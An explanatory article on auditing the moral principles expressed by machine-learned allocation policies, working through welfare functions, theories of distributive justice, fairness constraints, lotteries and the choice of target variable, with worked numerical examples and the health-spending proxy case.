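# Moral principles in learned allocation policies and how to audit them

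## Allocation policies, welfare functions and theories of fair distribution

A learned allocation policy is a rule, built by machine learning, that determines from facts about people who receives a scarce good, or in what order. The good may be a cash transfer, a transplant, a place in a care programme or a share of public funds. Public institutions already rely on such rules. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) mentions tutoring for students at risk of dropping out, public housing and early vaccination, and closely studies the profiling of job seekers in Germany and cash transfers to households in Ethiopia.

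There is not enough for everyone, so each of these rules puts some people ahead of others. That is a moral position, whether or not anyone chose it. A designer may have written it into the objective, or it may have come from the data, the choice of outcome for the model to predict, or the way engineers trained the system. A *value audit* tries to establish which moral principles a policy's decisions express. It requires some vocabulary from machine learning and more from moral philosophy.

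### The parts of an allocation policy

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assemble the problem from a handful of parts. The *features* (x) are what the institution knows about each person, such as age or work history. The *outcome* (y) is something it does not know yet, such as how long a person will stay unemployed. When engineers train a model to predict a measured outcome, that outcome is the model's *target variable*. A *utility function* (u) scores every combination of outcome and decision. The *capacity* (α) is the share of the population that the programme can serve. A policy (π) takes a person's features and returns a decision, or a probability of receiving the good, and the best policy solves this problem:

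maximise the average of u(y, π(x)), while keeping the average of π(x) at or below α

The first half of that line is the *objective function*, the quantity that engineers set up training to maximise. The second half is a constraint. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) list other constraints that real programmes face, including a fixed lending budget and a limit on the risk an insurer may carry.

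One example in the paper by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues concerns job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. The agency counts unemployment as long-term once it passes a fixed cut-off, say twelve months. Utility is 1 when the agency selects someone who would stay unemployed past the cut-off, and 0 otherwise. A model estimates each person's probability of doing so, and the agency selects people from the highest probability down until the places run out. This last step is the *decision rule*, here a threshold on the score.

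The example is called targeting the worst-off, and in one sense it does that, but its utility function counts someone who would be out of work for thirteen months exactly as much as someone who would be out for five years. It also doesn't measure *benefit*, which is how much better off a person would be with the good than without it (economists also call this the treatment effect), so a job seeker whom no amount of counselling would help can come top of the list.

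The capacity limit is also worth questioning. Most work on allocation takes it as fixed and looks for the best rule within it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat it as another of the planner's choices, along with what data to collect and how good the service is, and argue that enlarging a programme may do far more good than perfecting the ranking. An auditor who examines only the ranking takes as given someone else's decision about how many people should go without the service.

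### Three senses of "the policy's values"

A policy's values can mean what its designers intended, what its objective function contains, or what its decisions imply. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a briefing from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the same distinction for machine learning generally. It separates the task a designer wants the system to perform, the proxy objective the designer specifies so that the system can learn that task, and what the system actually does.

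The designers' intentions matter to an auditor mostly as *stated values*, the principles that designers, officials or the public say the policy should follow. The objective function is a formula that an auditor with access to the code can read. *Implied values* are the weights on people and on kinds of outcome that would make the policy's actual decisions the best ones. They are harder to identify because an auditor has to infer them from those decisions. They summarize a pattern of choices, but they need not be values that anyone has ever held, and the term does not imply that the software has beliefs.

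Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that receives money to help students pass an exit exam they need to graduate. The school wants the money to do as much good as possible, so it uses records of students from earlier programmes to train a model that predicts when aid will be effective. The model is trained only for accuracy, and its objective doesn't account for which students get help or how much each would benefit from passing. Students also respond to the policy. Some decline the places they are offered, and some applicants learn to look like good candidates. The group that ends up in the programme may therefore match neither what the school wanted nor what the model's objective would suggest.

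### Welfare functions and welfare weights

Economists write down views about distribution as *social welfare functions*. A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one number, so that a planner can rank allocations. Rosenfeld and Xu use a common form:

welfare of policy π = the average, over everyone, of w(x) × u(x, y; π)

Here u is what a person gets from the policy and w is that person's *welfare weight*, or how much a unit of benefit to them counts compared with a unit to someone else. The planner chooses the weights. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that setting them all to 1 is also a choice, since it commits the planner to the utilitarian position that a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. They extend the point to ordinary classifiers. Training a classifier to maximise accuracy means maximising a welfare function in which each person's utility depends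 only on whether the model predicts them correctly. Few people would defend this as an account of what a patient or a student has at stake.

Weights can also depend on how well off a person already is. A planner might add up the logarithms of people's welfare, or consider only the welfare of the worst-off person. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) groups the average, the geometric mean and the minimum into a single family, the power means.

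All of this assumes that one person's welfare can be compared with another's, but the theories differ in how much comparison they require. A utilitarian needs a common scale to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) counts it as a merit of a rule favouring the least advantaged that it requires much less, since the planner only has to identify the bottom position, not measure how far it lies below the others.

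An invented example helps distinguish the theories. Six people apply for three places in a programme. We assume the planner knows each person's welfare without a place and how much a place would increase it. Both numbers follow a convention from Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), in which each unit is an equal benefit no matter who receives it. The units therefore measure welfare, not money or hours of service.

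| Applicant | Welfare without a place | Gain from a place | Welfare with a place | Rise in logarithm | Rise in square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 13 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| E | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

### Who gets the places

Utilitarians aim for the greatest sum of benefits. D, B and C have the largest gains, so a utilitarian gives them the places, for a total gain of 15. A, the worst off of the six, is harder to help and gets no place. But the same sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and Parfit observes that utilitarians too will often put the badly off first, because they are likely to be easier to help.

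Parfit's *priority view*, or prioritarianism, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, even when they are harder to help. Their priority depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Parfit compares this to living high on a mountain, where people struggle to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down.

The crudest way to act on this is to serve the worst off first, regardless of how much they stand to gain. That selects A, B and C, for a total gain of 11, four units less than if D had A's place. A prioritarian who also considers gains must decide whether helping A justifies that loss. D would gain three times as much as A, so such a prioritarian would choose A only if a unit to A counts for more than three times as much as a unit to D. Summing the logarithms of welfare gives A that much priority and selects A, B and C, because a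 logarithm counts every doubling equally, and a place would double A's welfare but not quite double D's. Summing square roots also favours the worse off, but less strongly, and selects B, C and D, as the utilitarian does. Both formulas are prioritarian. Parfit acknowledges that the view does not fix how much priority the worse off should have, and says that people must use their judgement.

McCarthy defends the central idea of the priority view but argues that the view fails on ethical and conceptual grounds, and notes that early discussions mostly did not mention risk. A learned policy cannot avoid risk because it relies on predictions. Suppose that A's gain of 2 is an average of two equally likely outcomes, a gain of 4 and no gain, while the other gains are certain. If the planner takes the logarithm of A's expected welfare, A keeps the place. If the planner takes the logarithm of each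 possible result and then averages, A's score falls from 0.69 to 0.55, below D's 0.62, and D gets the place instead. Two designers could therefore both say that they had maximised the sum of logarithms, yet select different people.

Rawls's *difference principle* gives the worst off stricter priority. It treats the better prospects of people at the top as just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. Economists formalize this as *maximin*, the rule of making the lowest level of welfare as high as possible. In the table above, A can reach at most 4, so the highest attainable minimum is 4. Any list that includes both A and B achieves this, so maximin doesn't determine whether the third place goes to C, D, E or F.

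*Leximin* breaks the tie. It compares the worst-off person under each option, then the second worst off if those are equal, and so on. The second-lowest level is 7 if C gets the third place, whereas C stays at 4 if anyone else gets it, so leximin selects A, B and C. Rawls states this lexical version but doubts that actual cases will need it, because he thinks that when the better off could gain a lot, there will surely be some way to help those below as well. That may be right about the institutions of a whole society, but it does not hold when the goods are three indivisible places.

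Rawls's difference principle applies primarily to the basic structure of society, and it uses representative positions, such as that of the unskilled worker. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished this from allocative justice, the division of a given stock of goods among definite people with known needs. Rawls remarked that in allocative justice it is natural to share goods according to desires and needs, or even to maximise the net balance of satisfaction. Rawls also avoided the name "maximin" for the difference principle, since it already referred to a rule for choice under great uncertainty. An allocation rule that a designer describes as Rawlsian may well use Rawls's formula, but Rawls's arguments for the formula do not automatically support the rule.

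Strict egalitarians care about the gaps between people. Parfit's Principle of Equality holds that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Giving the places to A, B and C leaves everyone between 4 and 9, the narrowest range that any choice of three can produce, so an egalitarian who measures inequality by that range chooses the same list as leximin. The best-known difficulty is Parfit's *levelling down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, then a misfortune that brings the better off down and helps nobody is in one way a change for the better. Egalitarians can reply that they also value total welfare, and that the loss outweighs the gain in equality. But this reply still implies that the misfortune is good in one respect, and many people see nothing good in it.

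Sufficientarians think that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not how they compare with others. Harry Frankfurt argued for this view in "Equality as a Moral Ideal". According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), which finds critical problems in his arguments, "enough" here means a standard of reasonable contentment that may differ from person to person. A designer who wants a formula might instead set one threshold for everybody and count the people who reach it. With the threshold at 8, the count is highest when B, C and D get the places. With the threshold at 10, the places go to D, E and F, who were the best off to begin with, because nobody else can reach the threshold and getting closer to it doesn't raise the count. This is an objection to the head count and may not apply to Frankfurt's own doctrine.

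### Different theories, same people

Worst-off-first, leximin, the sum of logarithms and strict equality all give A, B and C. Total gain, the sum of square roots and a head count at 8 all give B, C and D. An auditor who knows only that a policy chose A, B and C can rule out that it maximised total gain, provided it used the numbers in the table, but cannot say much about which principle it did follow.

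The auditor would learn more from a table in which a place does nothing for A. Worst-off-first still gives A the place. Leximin and the sum of logarithms now give it to D, because it would raise D's level but not A's. Strict equality also gives it to A, for the uncomfortable reason that wasting the place leaves a narrower range of levels than letting D pull further ahead.

With five places instead of three, total gain, worst-off-first, leximin and the sum of logarithms all leave out only F. An auditor may therefore learn very little about a generous programme's principles from its decisions, because the programme seldom has to choose.

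### Facts the table lacks

Choosing how to record welfare in a dataset also means deciding who counts as worse off. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, those who are worse off at the time, or those with more urgent needs, and shows that the answers can conflict. For example, someone may be badly off this year after decades of comfort. Most administrative data cover only a short part of a person's life, so a policy learned from them will tend to favour people who are worse off at the time, without anyone having considered the alternatives.

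Other theories need facts that measuring welfare would not supply. Parfit could judge distributions from welfare numbers alone because he stipulates in his lecture that nobody in his examples deserves more than anyone else or has a prior claim. Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, from the book *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, denies that we can judge a distribution this way. On this libertarian view, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, or received by just transfer from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers the repair of past injustice. If everyone is entitled to what they hold, the distribution is just, whatever its pattern.

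In Nozick's best-known example, a million people start from a distribution that is fair by any standard the reader likes, and each chooses to pay twenty-five cents extra to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends the season $250,000 richer. The new distribution no longer fits the old pattern, but Nozick thinks no one has grounds for complaint. Principles that consider only who ends up with what, which Nozick calls end-result principles, leave out the history that made the outcome legitimate. Nozick counts the whole of welfare economics among them. In the six-applicant case, the relevant question would be who is entitled to the places. If F had paid into the programme for years under a contract that promised a place, F would have a strong claim, but the table would not record the payments or the contract.

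Theories of desert also need history, since what people deserve depends on what they have done. So does a kind of liberal egalitarianism which holds that people should answer for their choices but not for their starting position. The idea about starting position comes partly from Rawls, who regards social circumstances and luck in the "natural lottery" of talents as equally arbitrary from a moral standpoint. Parfit describes a view that also takes account of choice, on which people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a special claim to be raised to the level of others. A liberal egalitarian would treat A differently depending on whether A is at 2 because of an illness from birth or because A gambled away a comfortable income, but A's row in the data is the same in both cases. Real data sets often contain traces of past conduct, such as missed appointments or unpaid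 bills. A policy that lowers people's priority because of these traces may be holding them responsible for their choices, or it may be penalising them for circumstances they could not help.

When a good cannot be divided, Parfit notes, justice may require only a fair lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies this idea to learned policies. It starts from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, on which an institution that cannot satisfy every claim can still respect each one by giving each claimant a chance. A fixed ranking gives the person just below the cutoff no chance. An equal lottery for the three places gives each of the six applicants a probability of one half, with an expected total gain of 10.5, slightly less than the 11 from serving the worst off first.

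That lottery can produce twenty different lists of three, including B, C and D, so a single list can neither refute nor support the claim that a policy drew lots. Rawls makes the general point with gambling, where a result is fair because people actually placed fair bets and played them out. It is not enough that fair bets could have produced the result, since they could have produced almost any result. To check a lottery, an auditor needs the record of the draw, or enough repeated rounds to tell whether the selection was random.

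## Reading the objective and the constraints

An auditor who can see a policy's code can start with its objective function and constraints, which express moral claims in mathematical form. They are easy to misread because formulas that look different can express the same claim, and a small constant that an engineer adds for technical reasons can change who receives the allocated good.

### Welfare formulas

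The power mean has one parameter, p. For n people with welfare u₁ to uₙ it is

W = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 0 this formula breaks down, and the geometric mean (the nth root of everyone's welfare multiplied together) replaces it. A second family, *alpha-fairness*, is common in telecommunications, where engineers use it to share out bandwidth. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, write it as

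W = the sum over everyone of u^(1−α) / (1−α), or the sum of log u when α = 1

When outcomes are certain, the two families rank them identically if p = 1 − α. In both, an extra unit to someone with welfare u counts in proportion to 1/u^α, so α sets the welfare weights. The table applies this to two people with welfare 2 and 8, and then to the six applicants for three places, where A is the worst off and F is the best off.

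| p | α | Theory | Weight of a unit at 2, relative to a unit at 8 | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Utilitarian | 1 | B, C, D |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Prioritarian, mild | 2 | B, C, D |
| 0 | 1 | Prioritarian (sum of logarithms) | 4 | A, B, C |
| −1 | 2 | Prioritarian, strong | 16 | A, B, C |
| −∞ | ∞ | Maximin | No limit | A, B and any third person |

The selection switches from D to A at an α of about 0.91. A designer who sets α to 0.8 is using a prioritarian formula, but among these six people it picks the same ones a utilitarian formula would.

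The intermediate values also assume more about welfare than the extremes do. Maximizing the total requires only that gains be comparable between people, and maximin requires only that levels be comparable. According to Berdoz and Wattenhofer, anything in between requires ratios of welfare to be meaningful. It must make sense to say that one person is twice as satisfied as another, which requires a welfare scale with a true zero.

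Alpha-fairness is undefined for welfare at or below zero, so in practice engineers add a constant to everyone's welfare. Chen and colleagues suggest doing this where necessary. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) builds such a constant into its objective for reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error. The constant can change the result. If we add just 1 to everyone's welfare in the six-applicant example, maximising the sum of logarithms gives the place to D instead of A, although nobody's gain has changed.

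The *generalised Gini welfare function* weights people by rank. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use the form

W = w₁ × (welfare of the worst off) + w₂ × (welfare of the second worst off) + … + wₙ × (welfare of the best off)

where the weights are positive and fall at every step. Nearly equal weights approach utilitarianism, and putting nearly all the weight on w₁ approaches maximin. In between, the function is closer to egalitarianism than to Parfit's priority view, because a person's weight depends on how many others are better off.

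For the six applicants, with weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the function selects A, B and C, who score 140 against 139 for B, C and D. If F's welfare rises from 9 to 15, the choice switches to B, C and D, by 149 to 146, even though F gets no place on either list. This happens because D, if selected, would no longer have the highest welfare, so D's welfare carries more weight. No value of α can produce this switch, because alpha-fairness adds up a separate term for each person.

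### Plain averages

A plain average, such as predictive accuracy, gives everyone equal weight. Two models that each diagnose 90 out of 100 patients correctly have the same accuracy, even if one makes all its mistakes on the poorest patients.

Rosenfeld and Xu describe correct predictions as a scarce resource that the choice of model distributes. A designer who thinks accuracy matters more to some people can weight each correct prediction by its value to the person concerned. The objective is still utilitarian, but it now reflects unequal stakes, which gives people a reason to exaggerate theirs.

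In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) ask how much weight a planner would have to give each person's utility to reach the same decisions as a trained classifier. The planner has a fixed budget of some good and maximises the weighted sum of everyone's utility, while the classifier minimises loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Hu and Chen prove that such weights exist for any set of decisions that minimises loss.

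The derivation is short. Assume one utility function for everybody, in which more of the good always helps, but by less and less. Given what the classifier has allotted, work out how much person i would gain from a little more, and call this mᵢ. If the planner cannot improve matters by moving a little of the good from one person to another, then weight times marginal gain must be the same for everyone:

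wᵢ × mᵢ = k, and so wᵢ = k / mᵢ

The constant k makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose a policy gives Ana 2 units of a good and Ben 6, and that utility is the logarithm of what each receives. The marginal gains are 1/2 and 1/6, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If utility is the square root instead, the same allocation implies weights of about 0.37 and 0.63. An auditor can recover the weights only after assuming a utility function.

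Hu and Chen extend the result to yes-or-no decisions by replacing mᵢ with the whole gain from receiving the good. The extension is valid but tells an auditor very little, because it makes each applicant's weight inversely proportional to their gain no matter whom the classifier selected. Among the six applicants, F would have the largest weight because F gains only 1, and every list of three would be equally good under these weights. A yes-or-no decision does support an inequality. For example, a policy that maximises a weighted sum and still prefers A to D must give A at least three times D's weight.

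### Fair chances or fair results

When A's gain was uncertain, A kept or lost the place depending on whether the planner averaged over the possible results before or after taking logarithms. The same choice determines whether a policy is optimized for fair chances or fair results. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a welfare of 1, and the welfare function is the geometric mean. An agency can toss a coin and raise the winner to 9, split the good at some loss and raise both to 4, or give the whole good to Ana.

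| Option | Possible results (Ana, Ben) | Welfare of expected outcomes | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 5 | 3 |
| Split the good | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Give it to Ana | (9, 1) | 3 | 3 |

With the coin, each person can expect 5 on average, and the geometric mean of 5 and 5 is 5. But each actual toss leaves one person at 9 and the other at 1, which has a geometric mean of 3. A designer who maximises the welfare of expected outcomes therefore tosses the coin, while one who maximises expected welfare splits the good. By the measure of expected welfare, tossing the coin is no better than giving the good to Ana, since either way one person ends up at 9 and the other at 1. If the welfare function were a plain average, it would make no difference whether the designer took the expectation before or after applying it.

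Researchers disagree about whether to average over runs before or after applying the welfare function. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise expected welfare, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair on every run and evens out only on average. Siddique and colleagues maximise the welfare of expected returns, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness when the welfare function is nonlinear. This argument is weak, because the nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ but not which of them is fair.

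An engineer may have chosen to maximise the geometric mean of expected returns for computational rather than moral reasons. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the expected geometric mean is computationally intractable, even approximately, whereas an efficient method exists for the geometric mean of expected returns.

Uncertainty can also make two formulas disagree even though they rank certain distributions identically, because they treat risk differently. Suppose a policy can either give Ana and Ben 4 each for certain or toss a fair coin that gives both 9 or both 1. The expected geometric mean (p = 0) is higher for the coin toss, at 5 against 4, while the expected sum of logarithms (α = 1) is higher for the certain result, at 2.77 against 2.20.

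### Constraints as commitments

A constraint is a requirement that the designer will not give up for any gain in the objective. The best-known constraints compare groups, such as men and women. *Demographic parity* requires a policy to select the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group, where "qualified" means whatever the target variable records. *Calibration* applies to scores, not selections. For example, among people with a score of 0.7, seven in ten should turn out to be qualified in every group.

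Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply for a total of 40 places, and 60 people in the first group qualify but 20 in the second. A policy that identifies qualified people perfectly meets equal opportunity by selecting 30 from the first group and 10 from the second, half of the qualified people in each. Demographic parity requires 20 from each group, a third of the qualified people in the first and all of them in the second. Calibration does not help to choose between these criteria, because the same accurate scores underlie both selections.

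The choice depends partly on why fewer people in the second group qualify. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) tries to make assumptions about such causes explicit. It divides what affects a person's prospects into circumstances, for which nobody should hold the person accountable, and "effort", which is everything else. A person's advantage is the difference between what the algorithm gives them and what their effort merits. Equality of opportunity requires people with the same effort to have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their circumstances.

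The Rawlsian version of this idea treats effort as an absolute amount, while the luck egalitarian version treats it as a person's rank among people in the same circumstances. Heidari and colleagues imagine four job applicants. Alice and Bob have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice the same prospects as Bob. The luck egalitarian version gives her the same prospects as Ben, since each is the more educated applicant of their gender.

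Each fairness criterion then matches one of these versions, given an assumption about merit:

- Demographic parity is Rawlsian if everyone merits the same.
- Equalised odds, which adds equal selection rates among the unqualified to equal opportunity, is Rawlsian if people with the same true outcome merit the same.
- Predictive value parity, a relative of calibration which requires a yes or a no to be right equally often in every group, is luck egalitarian if the prediction itself reflects what a person merits.

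These are large assumptions. If the second group in the 40-place example had worse schools, few Rawlsians would hold its members accountable for failing to qualify.

Other authors match constraints to moral principles differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) links equal opportunity to egalitarianism, but traces demographic parity to a liberal ideal of equal treatment, citing Nozick, and then criticises this translation of the ideal into a constraint. Demographic parity has thus been linked to both Rawls and Nozick. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) adds that Rawlsian equality of opportunity also calls for education and extra support for underprivileged groups, which no statistic about an algorithm's outputs can capture. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), equality of opportunity between groups is compatible with any amount of inequality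 within them.

Chen and colleagues avoid labels and ask which value of α would lead to demographic parity. They model a disadvantaged group with lower baseline welfare and vary how much its members benefit from selection. When they benefit somewhat less than others do and the policy selects 60% of the population, parity corresponds to an α of 0.833. Parity usually appeared at values below 1, and in those cases the sum of logarithms would favor the disadvantaged group more than parity does, selecting a larger share of it than of everyone else. The exception was a scenario in which selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group, as when people lose their homes after failing to repay a mortgage. Parity may then require selecting people whom selection would harm, which no value of α supports.

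Equal opportunity typically required an even smaller α when there were fewer places than qualified people. When there were exactly as many places as qualified people, a policy could satisfy equal opportunity only by selecting exactly the qualified people, so the constraint added nothing beyond accuracy. These results assume that within each group the policy first serves the people who benefit most, which a real policy may not do.

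A designer also cannot always restate a constraint as a welfare function. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) proves that optimising under a fairness constraint and maximising social welfare lead to different rules for choosing algorithms, and that neither kind of rule can reproduce the other. In one of its examples, a welfare-maximising designer who cares more about fairness loses more when equalised odds is imposed. Hu and Chen's theorem is consistent with this because they fit weights to one finished set of decisions, not to a rule for making many.

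### Constraints that leave everyone worse off

Parfit's levelling down objection applies to constraints that require equality between groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes a hypothetical model for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Engineers can first reclassify doubtful cases among Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms do too much harm. If a gap remains, the engineers can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

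The paper blames the way engineers use parity. Parity requires two rates to match but doesn't specify how high they should be, so a policy that selects nobody satisfies demographic parity as well as one that selects everybody. Engineers then look for the most accurate model that meets the constraint. Changing the least certain cases in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other, usually loses the least accuracy. Tests with two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, produced this pattern. Fairness reports tend to give only the gap between the rates, which hides the pattern, so an auditor should ask for each group's rate before and after the constraint is applied.

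In those tests one group still gained, but Hu and Chen show that both can lose. They train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates people with a straight boundary, and gradually reduce the disparity it may have between groups. They measure a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive a positive decision. Sometimes tightening the constraint changes nobody's decision. At other points it takes positive decisions away from one group without giving any to the other, and sometimes both groups end up worse off. A decision-maker who always prefers the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, under which an option that everyone prefers is better. Hu and Chen found such cases in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records.

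The paper's model does not fix the number of places. When a programme has a fixed number and fills them all, the selection rates of two groups cannot both fall, because a lower rate for one means a higher rate for the other. Both groups can still benefit less if places move to people who gain less from them.

Defenders of group fairness reply that equality can be combined with other requirements. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) proposes adding a floor for each group's utility, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the proposal. If the floor is set at what the better-off group already had, levelling down becomes impossible. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses two alternatives, a minimum rate for every group and maximin applied to groups, though it notes that earlier advocates of maximin did not explain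 why groups are the right unit. These replies work, but they give up strict parity. The code should make explicit that a designer who adopts one is committed to a mix of egalitarian and either sufficientarian or Rawlsian principles.

### Rankings and lotteries

A ranking gives the person just below the cut-off no chance, even if their score and that of the last person served differ by less than the model's margin of error. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* takes two conditions from Broome's account of fairness. People with stronger claims should have a better chance, and a stronger claim should not completely override a weaker one. A ranking fails the second condition and an equal lottery fails the first, but a lottery that weights each person's chance by the strength of their claim meets both.

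A claim here is a reason of fairness for giving the good to a particular person, and it may rest on need, desert or merit. For a utilitarian, the people who miss out are owed nothing more once the total benefit is as large as possible. On Broome's view they still have claims, and a real chance of receiving the good partly satisfies those claims.

If two patients need the same kidney and would survive with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, always choosing the first seems harsh on the second. But the philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can itself be very unfair, and the paper illustrates this with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, where the second patient might win. If each patient's chance of winning equals their chance of survival, the lottery lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.0098 in both cases, so this loss does not explain why the lottery seems less fair in the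 second case. Hooker's objection must therefore concern the wrong done to the stronger claimant when the weaker one wins.

The paper proposes a partial lottery that gives some places outright to the strongest claimants and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. The researchers tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, with places for a quarter of the job seekers. Of the people selected by ranking alone, about 63% stayed unemployed for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places lowered that figure by only 0.8%. In another version, the researchers trained eleven models on different random samples of the data and drew lots among people whom some models selected and others did not. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered the figure by 0.2%. These figures measure correct predictions, not benefit, so they do not show how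 much a lottery would reduce welfare.

The case for lotteries is stronger when many institutions use the same model, because a person the model underrates would otherwise lose everywhere. Independent draws make that less likely. The case is weaker where the decision should not compare people at all, which is why the paper excludes criminal trials. *Measuring the right thing* doubts that a lottery for jobs would feel fair, even though it would satisfy demographic parity.

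*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies which act partly at random can be fairer. But reinforcement learning also uses random choices to help a decision-maker learn and improve its own results. An auditor who finds a random draw in the code must therefore check what sets the odds, because they may be unrelated to anyone's claim.

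## Checking what the system was trained to predict

An objective function combines numbers about people, and engineers must also decide what those numbers measure. Two hospitals could use the same formula, have the same number of places and say they aim to help the patients in greatest need. If one trained its model to predict next year's medical bills and the other to predict illness, they would help different patients.

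The target variable can carry more moral content than the stated aim. An aim often has to be vague for people who disagree to support it, but a target variable must be specific because engineers need a number for every person in the training data. Whoever chooses the variable settles questions that the aim leaves open, such as whether pain counts as well as the risk of death, and how far into the future a benefit still counts.

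### Comparing the target with the aim

An auditor can make the comparison in four steps.

1. Name the aim. Programme documents may support several readings. "Managing high-risk patients" could mean relieving illness or cutting the insurer's costs, and a policy may pass under one reading and fail under the other.
2. Name the measured target. The auditor needs the exact quantity, the period it covers and the records it comes from, for example "total insurance claims in the following year".
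3. List who scores differently on the two. If the aim is to relieve illness and the target is claims, the list includes sick people who cannot take time off work to see a doctor, and fairly healthy people who see specialists often.
4. Compare people with equal scores on a better measure of the aim. If the sick people who rarely see a doctor turn out to be in worse health than others with the same score, the policy ranks them too low by the standard of its own aim.

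The last step is a calibration test on a new outcome. If R is the score and H is the better measure of the aim, the auditor checks whether

average of H, given R, in group 1 = average of H, given R, in group 2

at every value of R. A model can pass this test for the outcome it predicts and fail it for the outcome that people care about.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had access to the product's inputs, scores and objective function, which outsiders rarely get to see.

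"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in a care management programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs did not include race.

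The scores predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who tested only how well the model predicted spending would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 versus 3.8). They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

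Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, spending averaged $1,801 a year less for Black patients than for white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care on offer than those assigned to a white doctor. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the effects of these barriers and of how doctors treat Black patients, and making it more accurate will not remove them.

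Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the first step of the check. Part of the programme's purpose was to reduce costs, and by that standard the scores treated the two groups alike. But total spending is a doubtful target even for a manager who cares only about money. According to the paper, care management doesn't reduce costs overall but mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, so the relevant spending is the part a programme could avoid.

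The researchers simulated a correction to measure the size of the problem. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target variable. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

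| Target variable | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by a few percentage points on the usual measures of performance, and a designer could have defended any of them. Yet the choice of model nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

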